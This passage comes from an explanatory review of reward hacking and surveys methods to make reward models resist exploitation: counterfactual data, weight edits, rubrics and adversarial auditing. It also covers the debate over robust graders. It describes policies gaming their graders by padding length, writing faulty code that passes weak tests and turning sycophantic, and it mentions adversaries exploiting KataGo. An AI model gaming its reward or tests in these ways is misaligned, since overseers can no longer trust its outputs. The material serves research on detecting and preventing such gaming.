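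The amount of labelling needed depends mostly on how well each correction generalises. If a reward model has 10,000 exploitable errors, fixing one per round takes 10,000 rounds, whereas fixing half of the remaining errors each round leaves fewer than one, on average, after 14 rounds. Adv-RM's adversary found no further attacks after two rounds, which suggests that some corrections generalise widely, but the poor transfer between attacks in the tests by Tamber and colleagues suggests that others do not.

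### Removing a cue

When developers know which cue a policy exploits, they can try to make the reward model ignore it. *ODIN* trains a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one meant to measure quality independently of length, and then trains the policy only on the second.

In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, this method produced the longest answers, about four times the original length, possibly because a score that is unrelated to length among the training answers can still rise for much longer ones. The result comes from a single setting with a weak KL penalty, so the method may work better elsewhere. Penalising length directly can lead a policy to exaggerate another cue instead, such as confidence.

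Developers use counterfactual training data to stop a reward model from learning to reward an irrelevant cue, such as length. They change the cue and keep the rest of the comparison the same. Suppose people prefer an answer with two more correct facts and 100 more words. A reward model that starts with weights of zero learns to reward both. The developer can add a comparison in which the preferred answer has two more facts but is 100 words shorter. The differences in facts and words, (2, 100) and (2, −100), add up to (4, 0), so the first step of training rewards only the facts.

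RRM applies the same idea without targeting a specific cue. It adds comparisons in which an answer to the question beats a random answer to a different question. The random answer may be long, polite and well formatted, so the reward model can't rely on those cues to pick the better answer. RRM did well in tests by Bukharin and colleagues, but training stayed stable for longer with Adv-RM, which uses answers chosen by an adversary.

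Changing too many things at once seems to help less. Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, but typing errors and moved words still fooled it 92.7 per cent of the time. Correction can also go too far, as in the newer reward models that give correct solutions lower scores for being long.

*HARVE* (2026) removes a cue without any retraining. It starts from pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers an exploitative answer to a good one, and averages the differences between their features to find a direction v of length 1. It then subtracts that direction from the weights w of the final layer:

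new w = w − α(w·v)v

Here α is the strength of the edit. For example, let the features be accuracy and length, both with a weight of 2, and let v be (−0.6, 0.8), so that exploitative answers are less accurate and longer. With α at 1, the new weights are 2.24 and 1.68. The exploitative answer now ties with the good one instead of beating it, but a longer answer that is equally accurate still scores higher, because the edit removes only one combination of features. With several kinds of exploitation, the method removes several directions at once, along with any useful information they carry.

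*IR³* (2026) splits a reward into a clean part and an exploitable part, then corrects the policy with further training. The developer can drop the exploitable part, subtract it from the reward, or set a limit on it and increase the penalty whenever the policy exceeds the limit. All three options depend on identifying the exploitable part correctly.

### Checkable rewards and rubrics

For some tasks, developers do not need a learned reward model. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so no answer can score higher than a correct one. This prevents exploitation by exaggeration but not by mimicry, because a wrong answer can still pass the check.

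Policies rewarded for passing two simple tests learned to write faulty programs that passed them. Fu and colleagues cite work by Yuan's group showing that checks of the final answer can reward invalid reasoning that happens to reach the right result. Yuan's group proposed also scoring the intermediate steps, using written lists of criteria called rubrics.

A rubric can also cover tasks without a single correct answer. A judge model checks each criterion and adds up the points. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 2 points for the right diagnosis and 1 point each for mentioning side effects, dosage and when to see a doctor. A policy can't gain by listing more side effects, because they earn at most 1 point. But a wrong diagnosis with all three extras gets 3 points, more than a correct diagnosis alone. The judge is also a learned detector, so it may give the point for a vague sentence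 about side effects. A rubric makes the cues visible and limits the reward for each, but it gives the policy no reason to include anything the rubric omits.

Learning to cheat on checkable tasks may affect a model's other behaviour. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a "Hacker" policy to find weaknesses in a reward model, and an "Auditor" that used the reward model's internal activity to detect answers exploiting those weaknesses. A Hacker trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic, although it received no direct reward for sycophancy. An Auditor trained on one kind of task also helped to suppress exploitation in others. The policy may have learned a general tendency to exploit its reward, or the two kinds of exploitation may share features.

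### Whether to aim for a robust grader

None of these remedies has produced a reward model that withstands unlimited optimisation, and some researchers doubt that any will. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argued in 2023 that no machine learning system with a non-trivial task had withstood a well-resourced attack. Its most striking example is KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. An adversary trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo beat it in 97 per cent of games. Go programs train specifically to beat opponents, so one might expect them to be unusually hard to exploit.

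The essay gives subjective estimates of a 20 per cent chance that the problem will be solved before AI transforms society and a 35 per cent chance that it will never be solved. It recommends more work on training methods that still work when the grader has weaknesses. For instance, training a system to imitate good examples gives it less incentive to exploit those weaknesses, but also limits it to roughly human performance.

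The AI researcher Alex Turner goes further and rejects robust grading as a goal, calling it "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural" in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*. Turner's example is an AI meant to make diamonds. If the AI cares only about how many diamonds an expert thinks a plan will produce, it has a reason to search for plans that the expert overrates. An AI that cares about diamonds themselves can still make mistakes, but it has no reason to search for plans that fool its own judgment, because those plans would produce fewer diamonds.

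Turner does not object to using rewards in training. Reward strengthens whatever patterns of thought led to it, and these need not include a desire for reward or for high grades. A flawed grader could therefore produce an AI with good aims, as long as the grader's flaws did not affect the behaviour that occurred during training.

That condition is also the main weakness of the argument. If the grader mistakes pictures of diamonds for diamonds and rewards a plan that produces pictures, the AI may come to value pictures and would then pursue them just as effectively. The grader has to judge fewer plans correctly than it would if the AI were searching for its errors, but it still has to be right about the plans that come up in training. The argument for relabelling depends on the same condition. Turner's approach also gives no protection when developers generate many answers and keep the one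 with the highest score, because that selection favours overrated answers whatever the policy has learned to value.

How robust a grader needs to be therefore depends partly on what policies learn from exploiting graders. Researchers could test what a policy has learned by telling it about a weakness in a new grader, without training it further, and checking whether its answers change. A policy that had learned only habits such as flattery would answer much as before, but one that had learned to seek high scores would exploit the weakness.
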